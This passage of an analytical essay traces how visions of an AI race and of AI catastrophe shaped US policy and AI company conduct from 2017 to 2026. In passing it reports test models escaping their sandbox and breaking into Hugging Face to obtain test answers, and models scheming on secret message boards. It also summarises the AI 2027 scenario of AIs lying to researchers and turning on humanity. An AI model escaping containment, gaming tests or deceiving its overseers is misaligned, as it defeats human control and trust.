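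Transformer's spring 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology companies pushed this vision because it served them. In 2017 Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The data companies Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and both won large defense contracts.

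This shows that companies used the race, but not that they invented it. Transformer itself dates the fear to the Chinese plan, which officials could read for themselves. The industry also disagreed about what the race required. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, fought the export controls, while Anthropic wanted them tighter. Officials seem to have believed in the race. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with President Biden's top staff came back to China. Remarks to reporters are weaker evidence than minutes of meetings, but China came up so consistently that the concern was probably sincere.

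The Biden administration had acted on this idea in October 2022, when it barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. ChatGPT came out the next month, so public excitement about chatbots played no part. Several of the officials behind the controls had worked together at a Georgetown University research centre. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also served on Schmidt's commission and researched threats to human survival at Oxford. Like Licklider at ARPA, these officials had the idea before they got the jobs that let them act on it.

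But the government also had older reasons. In 2020 it had cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips, and before that it had pressed the Dutch not to sell China their best chip-making machines. Neither step required belief in AGI. The commission and its circle probably made the 2022 controls broader and quicker, but Washington had already chosen to restrict China's access to chip technology.

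### *Situational Awareness* and the policies of 2025

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a vivid account of the race in a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms contributed roughly another threefold increase, so the effective computation behind a model grew about tenfold a year. Over four years, this growth had taken OpenAI's models from writing barely coherent sentences to performing at the level of a clever high-school student. He thought a similar jump by 2027 could plausibly produce AGI.

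Copies of that AI would then do AI research and make a decade of progress in about a year. At that speed, a lead of a few months could decide a war. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and electricity, and he expected the government to take over the work. He also thought a comfortable lead over China would give Americans time to make the AI safe.

That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, but Congress did not set one up. The essay cannot have caused the chip controls either, since they were 20 months old when it appeared. Its effect on private investment is easier to trace. Aschenbrenner started a fund that bought shares in energy, chip and data-centre companies, and according to Transformer it came to manage more than $1.5 billion.

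President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order. But the Republican Party had promised the repeal the previous July, so R1 can only have served to justify a decision already made.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the plan treats winning the race as a matter of national security and the economy. Bajraktari, who runs the organisation that Schmidt founded to carry on the commission's work, called it the administration's most consequential AI policy so far in *Winning the AI Race*. In its earlier advice to the government, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it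 in support of every request, including faster approval for data centres and looser copyright rules.

Biden's and Trump's advisers meant different things by winning the AI race. Biden's wanted to reach AGI first and keep the best chips out of Chinese hands. Sacks wanted the world, including China, to depend on American technology, and several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a powerful chip, the H200, in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The vision of a race survived this change of policy, much as the vision of French greatness survived the change of reactor, so it can't explain why the policy changed. A new president and Nvidia's lobbying explain that better.

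Appeals to the race with China also failed to stop state governments from regulating AI. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests for the most powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but he said he did so because its rules depended on models' size and cost rather than how people used them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block most state AI laws for ten years. Supporters again cited China, and a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the race. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1 after objections from people who wanted to protect children, musicians and states' powers.

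The White House has kept trying to override state AI laws. Its proposal to Congress would do so without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary. Congress had not enacted the proposal by early December 2026. Meanwhile, Illinois passed the first state law requiring yearly independent audits of large AI developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

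### What China says it wants

Transformer argues from Chinese documents that China is not racing to AGI, which would mean that American policy rests partly on a mistake. The Chinese government's "AI+" initiative, its most detailed AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring paths to general AI. China's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which suggests that it sees AI more as a technology that will raise productivity for decades than as a weapon that one country gets first.

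Published plans are an imperfect guide, because a government building AGI secretly would not announce it. But a serious state project would need to gather scarce chips in one place, and Transformer's article reports no concerted effort to do so. Several Chinese companies say they want AGI, though they have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. China's leaders also have ambitions abroad. Three days after the American plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI.

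The American vision of a race may bring that race about. At a meeting in Shanghai that summer, one Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the American plan, about a race for global dominance, had made things very hard for Chinese people arguing for safety rules. This is one person's remark, but fear in each country could plausibly weaken the people in the other who want to slow down.

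### The letters of 2023

The vision of AI catastrophe reached a wide public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity, published a letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, who was setting up xAI at the time. No leading laboratory announced a pause. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed this statement, which asked for no specific action.

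Britain reacted fastest. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the same three executives on 24 May and announced a summit on AI safety two weeks later. At Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging AI's potential for catastrophic harm. Britain also set up an institute to test the most advanced models. The vision of catastrophe probably did change policy here, because no AI disaster had happened and British companies were not asking for such an institute. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in something after leaving the European Union, which helps explain why he moved first. The next government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in 2025 and put more weight on crime and national security.

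In October 2023 Biden ordered developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, more than anyone was then known to have used. A threshold that high makes sense only if the danger lies in future models, so the worry about catastrophe clearly shaped the order. The letters were only one source of that worry. Bruce Reed, a senior aide, told the Associated Press that Biden had been struck by fake images of himself, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given him more to worry about. The reporting rule lasted 15 months, until Trump revoked the order.

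### *AI 2027* and the vice president

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI because he doubted it would behave responsibly, published a detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, with four co-authors on 3 April 2025. They wrote it one period at a time, started again from scratch after reaching an ending, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025).

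In the story, an American company called OpenBrain builds AIs that take over most of its research in 2027. China, which is short of chips, steals one of the models. OpenBrain's AIs start to pursue goals of their own, and its researchers catch one lying to them. The company then has to choose between going back to a weaker model and continuing with the current one, with China only a few months behind.

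If OpenBrain presses on, the US government puts the AIs to work throughout the armed forces, and the AIs use the race with China as an excuse to spread further. Once they have built enough robots, they kill everyone with a biological weapon. If OpenBrain slows down, the government pools the country's computing power and brings in outside researchers, who build AIs whose reasoning people can read. The resulting superintelligence obeys a small committee of executives and officials, which happens to use its power fairly well. China's AI has meanwhile turned against its makers too, but it is weaker, and the Americans give it resources in deep space in exchange for its cooperation.

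Kokotajlo and colleagues called *AI 2027* a prediction, not a recommendation, and listed cutting corners on safety among the effects of a race. Some readers still took it as an argument for racing. In the scenario, China steals an American AI model, trails by months and never proposes to stop. Even the happier ending depends on America having more computing power than China. Readers who already feared China could conclude that the United States needed a longer lead and tighter security.

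Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in a May 2025 interview that he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it became too dangerous. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. His support for racing predated the paper. In February, two months before it appeared, he had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode with Kokotajlo, count Vance among the paper's millions of readers, but that does not show that it changed his mind.

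A calculation with invented numbers shows how a warning can push a reader the wrong way. Suppose an official puts the chance of disaster at 20% if both countries race, 5% if both slow down, and 60% if only America does, counting Chinese domination as a disaster. If q is the chance that China would slow down too, slowing is better when

5q + 60(1 − q) < 20

which means q must be above about 73%. An official who puts q at 75% will slow down. *AI 2027* then persuades her that racing carries a 40% risk, which should make her keener to slow, because q now needs to be only above 36%. But it also persuades her that China would not stop, and she cuts q to 30%. She now races, although she thinks racing is twice as dangerous as before. Much therefore turns on what Americans believe about China, where the scenario's authors and Transformer disagree.

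In November 2025 *AI 2027* gained a note explaining that 2027 had been the single most likely year for AGI when it was written, but that the median forecasts behind it, the dates by which AGI seemed as likely as not, had been somewhat later. The distinction was accurate, but most people had taken the title as a prediction, much as they had heard Strauss promise electricity too cheap to meter. Sceptics already had more influence in the White House, where the adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong".

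The damage does not seem to have lasted. In July 2026 Axios' *First look* (2026) previewed the group's next scenario, *AI 2040*, which recommends a verified slowdown by the United States and China. No American law or order can be traced to *AI 2027*, with either its original date or its later ones. It has mostly given people who already worried about AI a common story to refer to.

### What officials told a survey

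Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 specialists between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the specialists, 87% were current or former US government employees, with a median of ten years' service. The median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and 87% of respondents put it at 10% or more. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 15% to 75%. The median respondent expected AGI in 2032.

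The respondents were much less worried about mass death. About a quarter saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and most put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many of them evidently took "outside human control" to mean something milder, perhaps an AI agent that breaks its instructions and takes time to stop.

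The best-known result is that, among respondents who estimated both the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk society should accept, 61% put the risk at or above the acceptable level. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave both figures, so the 61% represents 34 people. Another quarter of the respondents were too uncertain to name an acceptable level.

The sample may also over-represent people who see AI as an important issue, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, recruited participants through its contacts and their recommendations, and the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, supported the work. The survey still shows that fear of losing control of AI is no longer confined to Bostrom's readers, but it cannot show what spread the fear, because nobody had asked such a group the same questions before.

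The survey reported in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) opened just after Anthropic had restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model, which was unusually good at hacking, and closed just before the summer's most serious incident. The respondents were therefore reacting to what AI could do, or to what they had read, and not yet to an AI that had escaped.

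They also saw AI as a race. Some wanted to win it, others wanted something like arms control, and 54% thought AI would make a clash between the United States and China more likely to escalate. Several complained that the government had so little expertise that companies could shape policy for profit. This is better evidence for Transformer's argument than any advertisement, because it comes from the people being lobbied.

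### June to December 2026

Trump's policy began to change before the incidents. In May 2026 he postponed a ceremony for an order on testing AI because he thought it might dull America's technological edge. Less than two weeks later he signed a similar one, as Newsday (2026) reported. Developers could let the government check their most advanced models for security risks for up to a month before release, but participation was voluntary. Trump most likely issued the order because of the new models' hacking ability, and most likely made it voluntary because of the race. The records test is hard to apply here because the government did not publish the details. In September a group of organisations asked for them in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

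In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a large online library of AI models, to get the answers to the test. Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Chinese company Moonshot then had to explain incidents of their own. A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at AI companies signed a letter about the danger of losing control of AI. *When It Comes to AI, Why Is 'Out of Control' the Goal?* (2026), published in the foreign-policy magazine The National Interest, used the break-in to argue for stronger federal oversight.

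ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported on 14 September that warnings from the industry had revived the debate about AI escaping control. The same day, according to the Associated Press, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". A poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), however, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. On 22 September, Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

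A week later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of the leading companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as one page of deliberately light commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised four layers of controls and audits, with outside evaluators and oversight by their boards. The text leaves room for later laws. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for taking responsibility.

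Basu treats the accord as Washington's answer to the summer's safety failures. That reading fits the terms, which include protection against unintended access to other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Two months of incidents drew such a promise from a president who disliked regulation, which decades of imagining an escaping AI had not done. Letting the companies police themselves suited both them and a president who wanted to stay ahead of China. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

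On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The order had little to do with either vision. He also asked Congress to put the name into law. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) reports that he had tested the name in social media polls and notes that the term already meant a hypothetical machine far beyond human ability. In November, Hendrix's *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (2026) described the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, correcting a reporter's "AI" to "SI" during a briefing on a nationwide halt to flights.

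The new name could still do some harm. If officials call a spam filter superintelligence, people who want to warn about actual superintelligence, or ban it, will first have to explain what they mean.

Trump's tone softened during the autumn. On 4 October he announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that he opposed any form of robust regulation, Bloomberg reported. His view of the danger changed with the news, the polls and the audience, but his condition about China, which had also held up the order in May, changed much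 less.

### The bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the three, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Separately, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence outright.

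Some of the bills' ideas predate the incidents. Altman suggested to a Senate committee in May 2023 that powerful models be licensed, and Casar's particular target, AI that builds better AI, is the intelligence explosion Good described in 1965. Other parts look like responses to the summer's incidents. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties, as OpenAI's did to Hugging Face. Like NASA's studies from before *Columbia* broke up, the catastrophe vision seems to have supplied plans that politicians could use when events forced them to act. Without the incidents, the bills would probably have had fewer supporters.

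### Do stories about risk narrow the choices?

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that these stories limit what governments consider. They compared a text from Yudkowsky's organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute that studies present harms to marginalised groups. The MIRI text predicts extinction unless governments can halt AI, Andreessen's manifesto promises abundance if they leave it alone, and DAIR's philosophy expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities resist. Oldenburg and Papyshev object, as they do to Good and Bostrom, that all three treat the future as nearly fixed, so each leaves only one acceptable policy. They see the same habit in law, for instance in the 10²⁶ threshold, which equates computing power with danger.

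They do not claim to know how the ideas reach policymakers, which three manifestos cannot show but the laws themselves can. Fear of extinction does not seem to have crowded out other concerns in governments that took it seriously. Biden's 2023 order dealt at length with discrimination, privacy and jobs. Britain's institute works on both extreme and everyday risks, as Oldenburg and Papyshev note. The main AI law that Congress passed in these years, the Take It Down Act of 2025, concerns intimate images published without consent, including fakes. The catastrophe story seems to have added policy options, such as testing models before release, more often than it removed them.

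The AI race has a stronger record of removing restraints on the technology than of creating them. Vance could not say whether America could pause, and Trump at first put off even voluntary testing because it might make the country lose its lead. At a summit in India in February 2026, the American delegation rejected global governance of AI altogether, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). By that spring, however, the administration was considering official talks with China about AI, with Bessent in charge.

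## What AI companies promise and what they do, 2024–2026

Since 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have each published essays about the future they expect AI to bring. All three foresee cures for diseases and far more wealth. They disagree most about who should hold the technology, and each man's answer suits his company.

### Three visions

In *The Intelligence Age*, published on 23 September 2024, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away (Morris 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*). He argued that neural networks keep improving with more computing power and data, so the main remaining job was to build enough chips and power stations. He feared that if AI stayed scarce, people would fight wars over it and it would become a tool for the rich (heise online, *OpenAI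 boss predicts "age of intelligence"*). In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote that agents that do real office work had arrived in 2025, that systems that reach new insights would probably come in 2026, and that useful robots might come in 2027. He also thought that intelligence "too cheap to meter" was within reach, the same promise Strauss had made about electricity.

Anthropic talked mostly about risks, and Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024 because he thought people also needed something to hope for. He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields, and estimated how fast it could make discoveries. Cell growth and clinical trials take time however capable the researchers are. But Amodei estimated that about one major technique a year drives more than half of progress in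 biology, and thought smarter researchers could have found many of these techniques sooner. Scientists knew of CRISPR in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone used it to edit genes. He guessed that AI could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He doubted that 100 years could fit into one, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

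In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, turned to the dangers of AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026), and he doubted that its institutions were mature enough to use it. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) thought the remedies more worth reading than the warnings. The remedies included tighter controls on chip exports and laws requiring companies to disclose how they test their models.

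Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August 2026. He expected everyone to have a personal superintelligent agent working around the clock on their health, money and hobbies. He thought AI would matter more for inventing things than for automating jobs, and he found it strange that people who expected AI to destroy most jobs would hurry to build it.

### Who should hold it

Amodei wanted democracies to develop powerful AI first. Under his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, keep chips from its adversaries and gain military superiority. It would then offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its aims, an offer he compared to Atoms for Peace. He hoped for an "eternal 1991" in which democracies kept their advantage. This approach gives a few American companies a great deal of power. Fortune (February 2026) quoted Amodei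 as being "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that had come about "almost by accident".

Altman's answer is wide access. In *Our principles* (April 2026), he wrote that either a handful of companies would control superintelligence or power would be decentralised among people, and that OpenAI wanted the second. The Decoder noted that he left out another possibility, a market of many competing providers. A world in which everyone rents AI from OpenAI would satisfy his principles. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, he told employees that autumn about three proposals for developing AI safely, in one of which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. In Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), he opposed having one dominant AI.

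Zuckerberg wanted individuals to have superintelligence, partly through models that anyone can download. He thought that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He thought universal access would also improve computer security by letting defenders repair every system.

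Zuckerberg's argument depends on people having roughly equal amounts of AI, but his plan does not provide for that. Meta would offer a free version to billions of people and auction extra computing power to those who want more. He also reassures readers of his essay that the police and the army will stay ahead of criminals because they will have more computing power and can get more intelligence out of the same models. By that reasoning, a rich litigant's AI lawyer would beat a poor litigant's. Balance is also harder to achieve in biology, where an attacker may need to succeed only once, and Zuckerberg concedes that history offers little guidance on that risk.

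Platformer objected that he had redefined AI safety as a question of who holds power instead of whether anyone can control the systems. The objection came shortly after news that OpenAI's models had schemed against the company on secret message boards. Fortune (August 2026) quoted another critic, Aguirre, who called Meta's path one of "human replacement" and wanted governments to pause advanced AI.

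### Barkett's four moves

Emilio Barkett of Columbia University compared Altman's and Amodei's 2024 essays closely in *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) and found four rhetorical moves in both:

- **Self-exemption** means disowning the role of prophet and then playing it. Amodei writes that he is put off by AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and goes on to predict the defeat of most diseases, a doubled lifespan and a lasting victory for democracy.
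- **Teleological naturalization** means presenting a company's decisions as the next step in history. Altman runs from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the "Intelligence Age", and sums up decades of disputed and expensive research as "deep learning worked".
- **Qualified acknowledgment** means conceding a risk and at once absorbing it into the good news. Altman grants that AI will change jobs, then remarks that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
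- **Implicit indispensability** means describing a future that nobody could reach without companies like the author's. Amodei mentions Anthropic only in passing, and neither man discusses his company's investors, revenue or competitors.

The two companies compete, and their leaders have very different public styles, so Barkett thinks they had good reason not to sound alike. He concludes that the similarity comes at least partly from their shared position. Both build a technology that few outsiders understand, under little regulation and considerable suspicion, and both need to justify their authority over it though no one elected them.

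Barkett acknowledges that he read only two texts, that imitation and market pressure may explain part of the likeness, and that he cannot tell whether either vision persuaded anyone because he did not study readers. Other explanations also fit. Amodei worked at OpenAI until the end of 2020, so the two men had years to pick up the same ideas. Vinge and Kurzweil had presented superhuman AI as inevitable long before these companies existed, so a writer does not need to run a laboratory to make that claim. Barkett is also a little hard on Amodei, whose concessions narrowed some of his claims. Amodei ruled out the fastest scenarios and admitted that nobody had a good answer to how people would earn a living once AI could do everything cheaply.

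Zuckerberg's essay came out later and makes a useful extra case, since Barkett had suggested studying Meta. It also treats superintelligence as inevitable, and it concedes risks and then moves on. In an earlier newspaper article with the same themes, Zuckerberg wrote that the question was not whether superintelligence would exist but who would have it, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*. But he openly promotes his own company, writing that other laboratories mostly build AI for companies and governments and that individuals will be better off if Meta leads. Meta's essay does not refute Barkett's claim, which he had limited to companies that stress safety, but that group has only two companies, so the claim is hard to refute at all.

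### Messages to investors

A simpler explanation is that the essays help to raise money. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, wondered about the timing of *The Intelligence Age*, since OpenAI was finishing a funding round of more than $6 billion. The round closed nine days after the essay appeared. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, also read the essay partly as a message to investors, and Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) compared many of Altman's statements to "hustles" or "pitches". Quartz saw *The Adolescence of Technology* as a positioning statement, in which the head of an AI company begs society for restraint while presenting his own company as the one that worries.

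The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because these companies are nearly always raising money. If a company spent 80% of its time in talks with investors or waiting for a round to close, there would be about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that four essays published on random dates all coincided with fundraising.

Barkett accepts the investor explanation but calls it incomplete. He thinks the essays also help create the role of humanity's steward, which their authors then fill. He may be right, but his account gives no way to tell whether a vision steers a company or only advertises it. The company's conduct might show which. If the vision steers the company, we would expect the company at some point to do something expensive that rivals with other visions do not do, and to give the vision as a reason in its internal papers. If the vision is only advertising, we would expect the company to do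 what makes money and drop any promise that gets in the way.

What companies promise and what they do can also match. A company that raises billions by promising cures has to show investors some medical results, much as the engineers van Lente studied had to work on what they had promised. Anthropic applied on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public, according to Parekh (2026). American law makes companies liable for misleading statements in such a filing, so repeating a promise there carries more legal risk than making it on the chief executive's own website.

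### Spending and hiring

*The Intelligence Age* called for more chips and electricity, and in January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres over four years. Such plans predated the essay. Newspapers had reported in February 2024 that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars for chip factories, and a month later that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion computer already called Stargate. Altman wrote in *Our principles* that OpenAI's habit of buying "huge amounts of compute" on a relatively small revenue came from its belief in universal prosperity, but OpenAI had already been buying on that scale for more than a year.

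Some evidence suggests that a belief came before the business case. Long Yue, writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, summarises an interview in which Altman recalled that most cloud, chip and energy companies called OpenAI crazy when it first asked for so much computing power. Microsoft was the first to agree. In early 2025 OpenAI's managers worried that revenue would not keep up with what they had ordered, so they started consumer and media products, partly to create demand for that capacity. Companies usually buy capacity to meet demand they already expect. However, Altman told this story after the bet had paid off, and the belief behind it was that bigger models would be better. People at OpenAI had held that belief for years, and it does not depend on a vision of universal prosperity. Amazon and Google also raised their spending steeply, though their chief executives published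 no comparable essay.

The essays may have worked better on suppliers, who have to build factories years ahead and so need to believe there will be customers. If so, the effect took time. Two days after *The Intelligence Age* appeared, the *New York Times* reported that executives at TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, had dismissed Altman as a "podcasting bro" after hearing his plans.

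Employees are another audience. A 2025 report by the investment firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. Anthropic's reputation for caution may have drawn some of them, but so may its fast-growing value. No company publishes figures that would show whether applications rose after an essay. Meta relied heavily on money, paying enormous sums in 2025 to hire researchers for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In 2026 it cut 8,000 jobs because of its turn towards AI. Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, saw some irony in Zuckerberg predicting plentiful jobs after making those cuts.

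### Medicine and automated research

Anthropic's work in science is the best candidate for a case where an essay changed what a company did, but its competitors made similar moves. In May 2025, seven months after *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic began giving researchers in biology and other sciences free use of its models, and that October it released a version of its chatbot Claude for the life sciences. OpenAI set up a science team the same autumn, and Google had released an AI "co-scientist" in February. Google DeepMind had been working on protein shapes long before any of these essays, and Amodei himself called its AlphaFold program an inspiration. By 2025 models were good enough to be useful in a laboratory, and drug companies could afford them, which gave all three companies a reason to act at about the same time. None of them publishes how much computing power or staff it devotes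 to medicine, so outsiders cannot check whether the share rose after the essay.

Altman's forecast that AI will have "novel insights" in 2026 looks more like an announcement than a vision, since he can see unreleased models and needs little foresight to predict what the next ones will do. Zeff (2025) noted in *Sam Altman thinks AI will have 'novel insights' next year* that his essays often hint at what OpenAI is working on next.

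The largest change in how the companies work has been the use of AI to build better AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei discussed this in a footnote, where he expected its effect to be smaller than people might imagine. By January 2026, according to Axios, AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own models.

OpenAI's plan to automate AI research began as a safety project. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it then had to a team that would build an automated researcher to work on keeping superintelligence under control. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised share. The goal of automating research outlasted its original safety purpose. In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an AI as capable as a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated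 AI researcher by March 2028.

### Open models and safety promises

Meta's record on openness allows the clearest comparison of words with conduct, because Zuckerberg has written about openness so often. In 2024 he called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", though he also said on a podcast that releasing a model might become unsafe if its abilities changed greatly, according to Fortune (2025). Meta's open Llama models then disappointed developers, and over the following year the company turned to models it could keep private and charge for. On the day of his 2026 essay, it released an open model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to open a version of the stronger Muse Spark.

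The essay did not cause Meta's return to open models, since Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) had reported the plan in April. The 2024 vision had not prevented Meta's retreat from them either. Zuckerberg spoke of openness during both, while Meta opened or closed its models as its position in the market changed. A company that is behind gains more from giving models away, because it has fewer paying customers to lose. In August 2025, OpenAI released its first large open models in six years, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown how popular such models could be.

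Zuckerberg's essay did come with new commitments. Meta's independent board will be able to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases meet them. Zuckerberg also wants a private mode for personal agents that even Meta cannot look into. Axios noted that Meta's current policies let it train on nearly every interaction, with the recent exception of an incognito mode. It is too early to tell what will come of either commitment.

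OpenAI's promises have become looser. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. *Our principles* has no such promise. Altman expects only that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". Euronews (2026) also noticed less emphasis on AGI.

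In February 2026, a month after Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to stop training more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. It argued that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would set the pace. But that same week it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, two uses Amodei had warned about in the essay. The Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

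Anthropic's refusal is the strongest evidence from these years that shared visions steer development, because it was expensive and rivals were willing to take the work. But the company's terms of use had already ruled out such uses, so Amodei's essay defended an existing policy. The promise Anthropic dropped, which could have required it to stop training, would have been the most expensive to keep, because a company that stops training soon has nothing competitive to sell.

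### Is AGI a good goal?

OpenAI's mission is still to make AGI benefit all of humanity, and other laboratories have also named AGI as their aim. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that this makes research worse. People use the term for different things, so they can seem to agree about what to build when they don't. The goal is also so vague that hardly any result can count against it, which encourages weak experiments. The word "general" lets researchers put off deciding what a system is for, who will use it and how to test it, and the paper calls the accumulated delay "generality debt". A laboratory that wants AGI cannot describe success the way a hospital can when it wants software to read its own scans. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals and more kinds of people to help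 choose them.

Their position paper does not measure the distortion. The nearest evidence is from Joel Klinger and colleagues, who found in 2020 that the range of topics in AI research had stopped widening in the mid-2010s, and that companies' research covered a narrower range than universities'. That could equally be because deep learning had started to work much better than other methods. The vagueness of the term "AGI" has caused trouble in contracts. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and the two companies reportedly once defined it by OpenAI's ability to earn $100 billion in profit. In 2025 they agreed that a panel of experts would have to verify any announcement that OpenAI had reached AGI.

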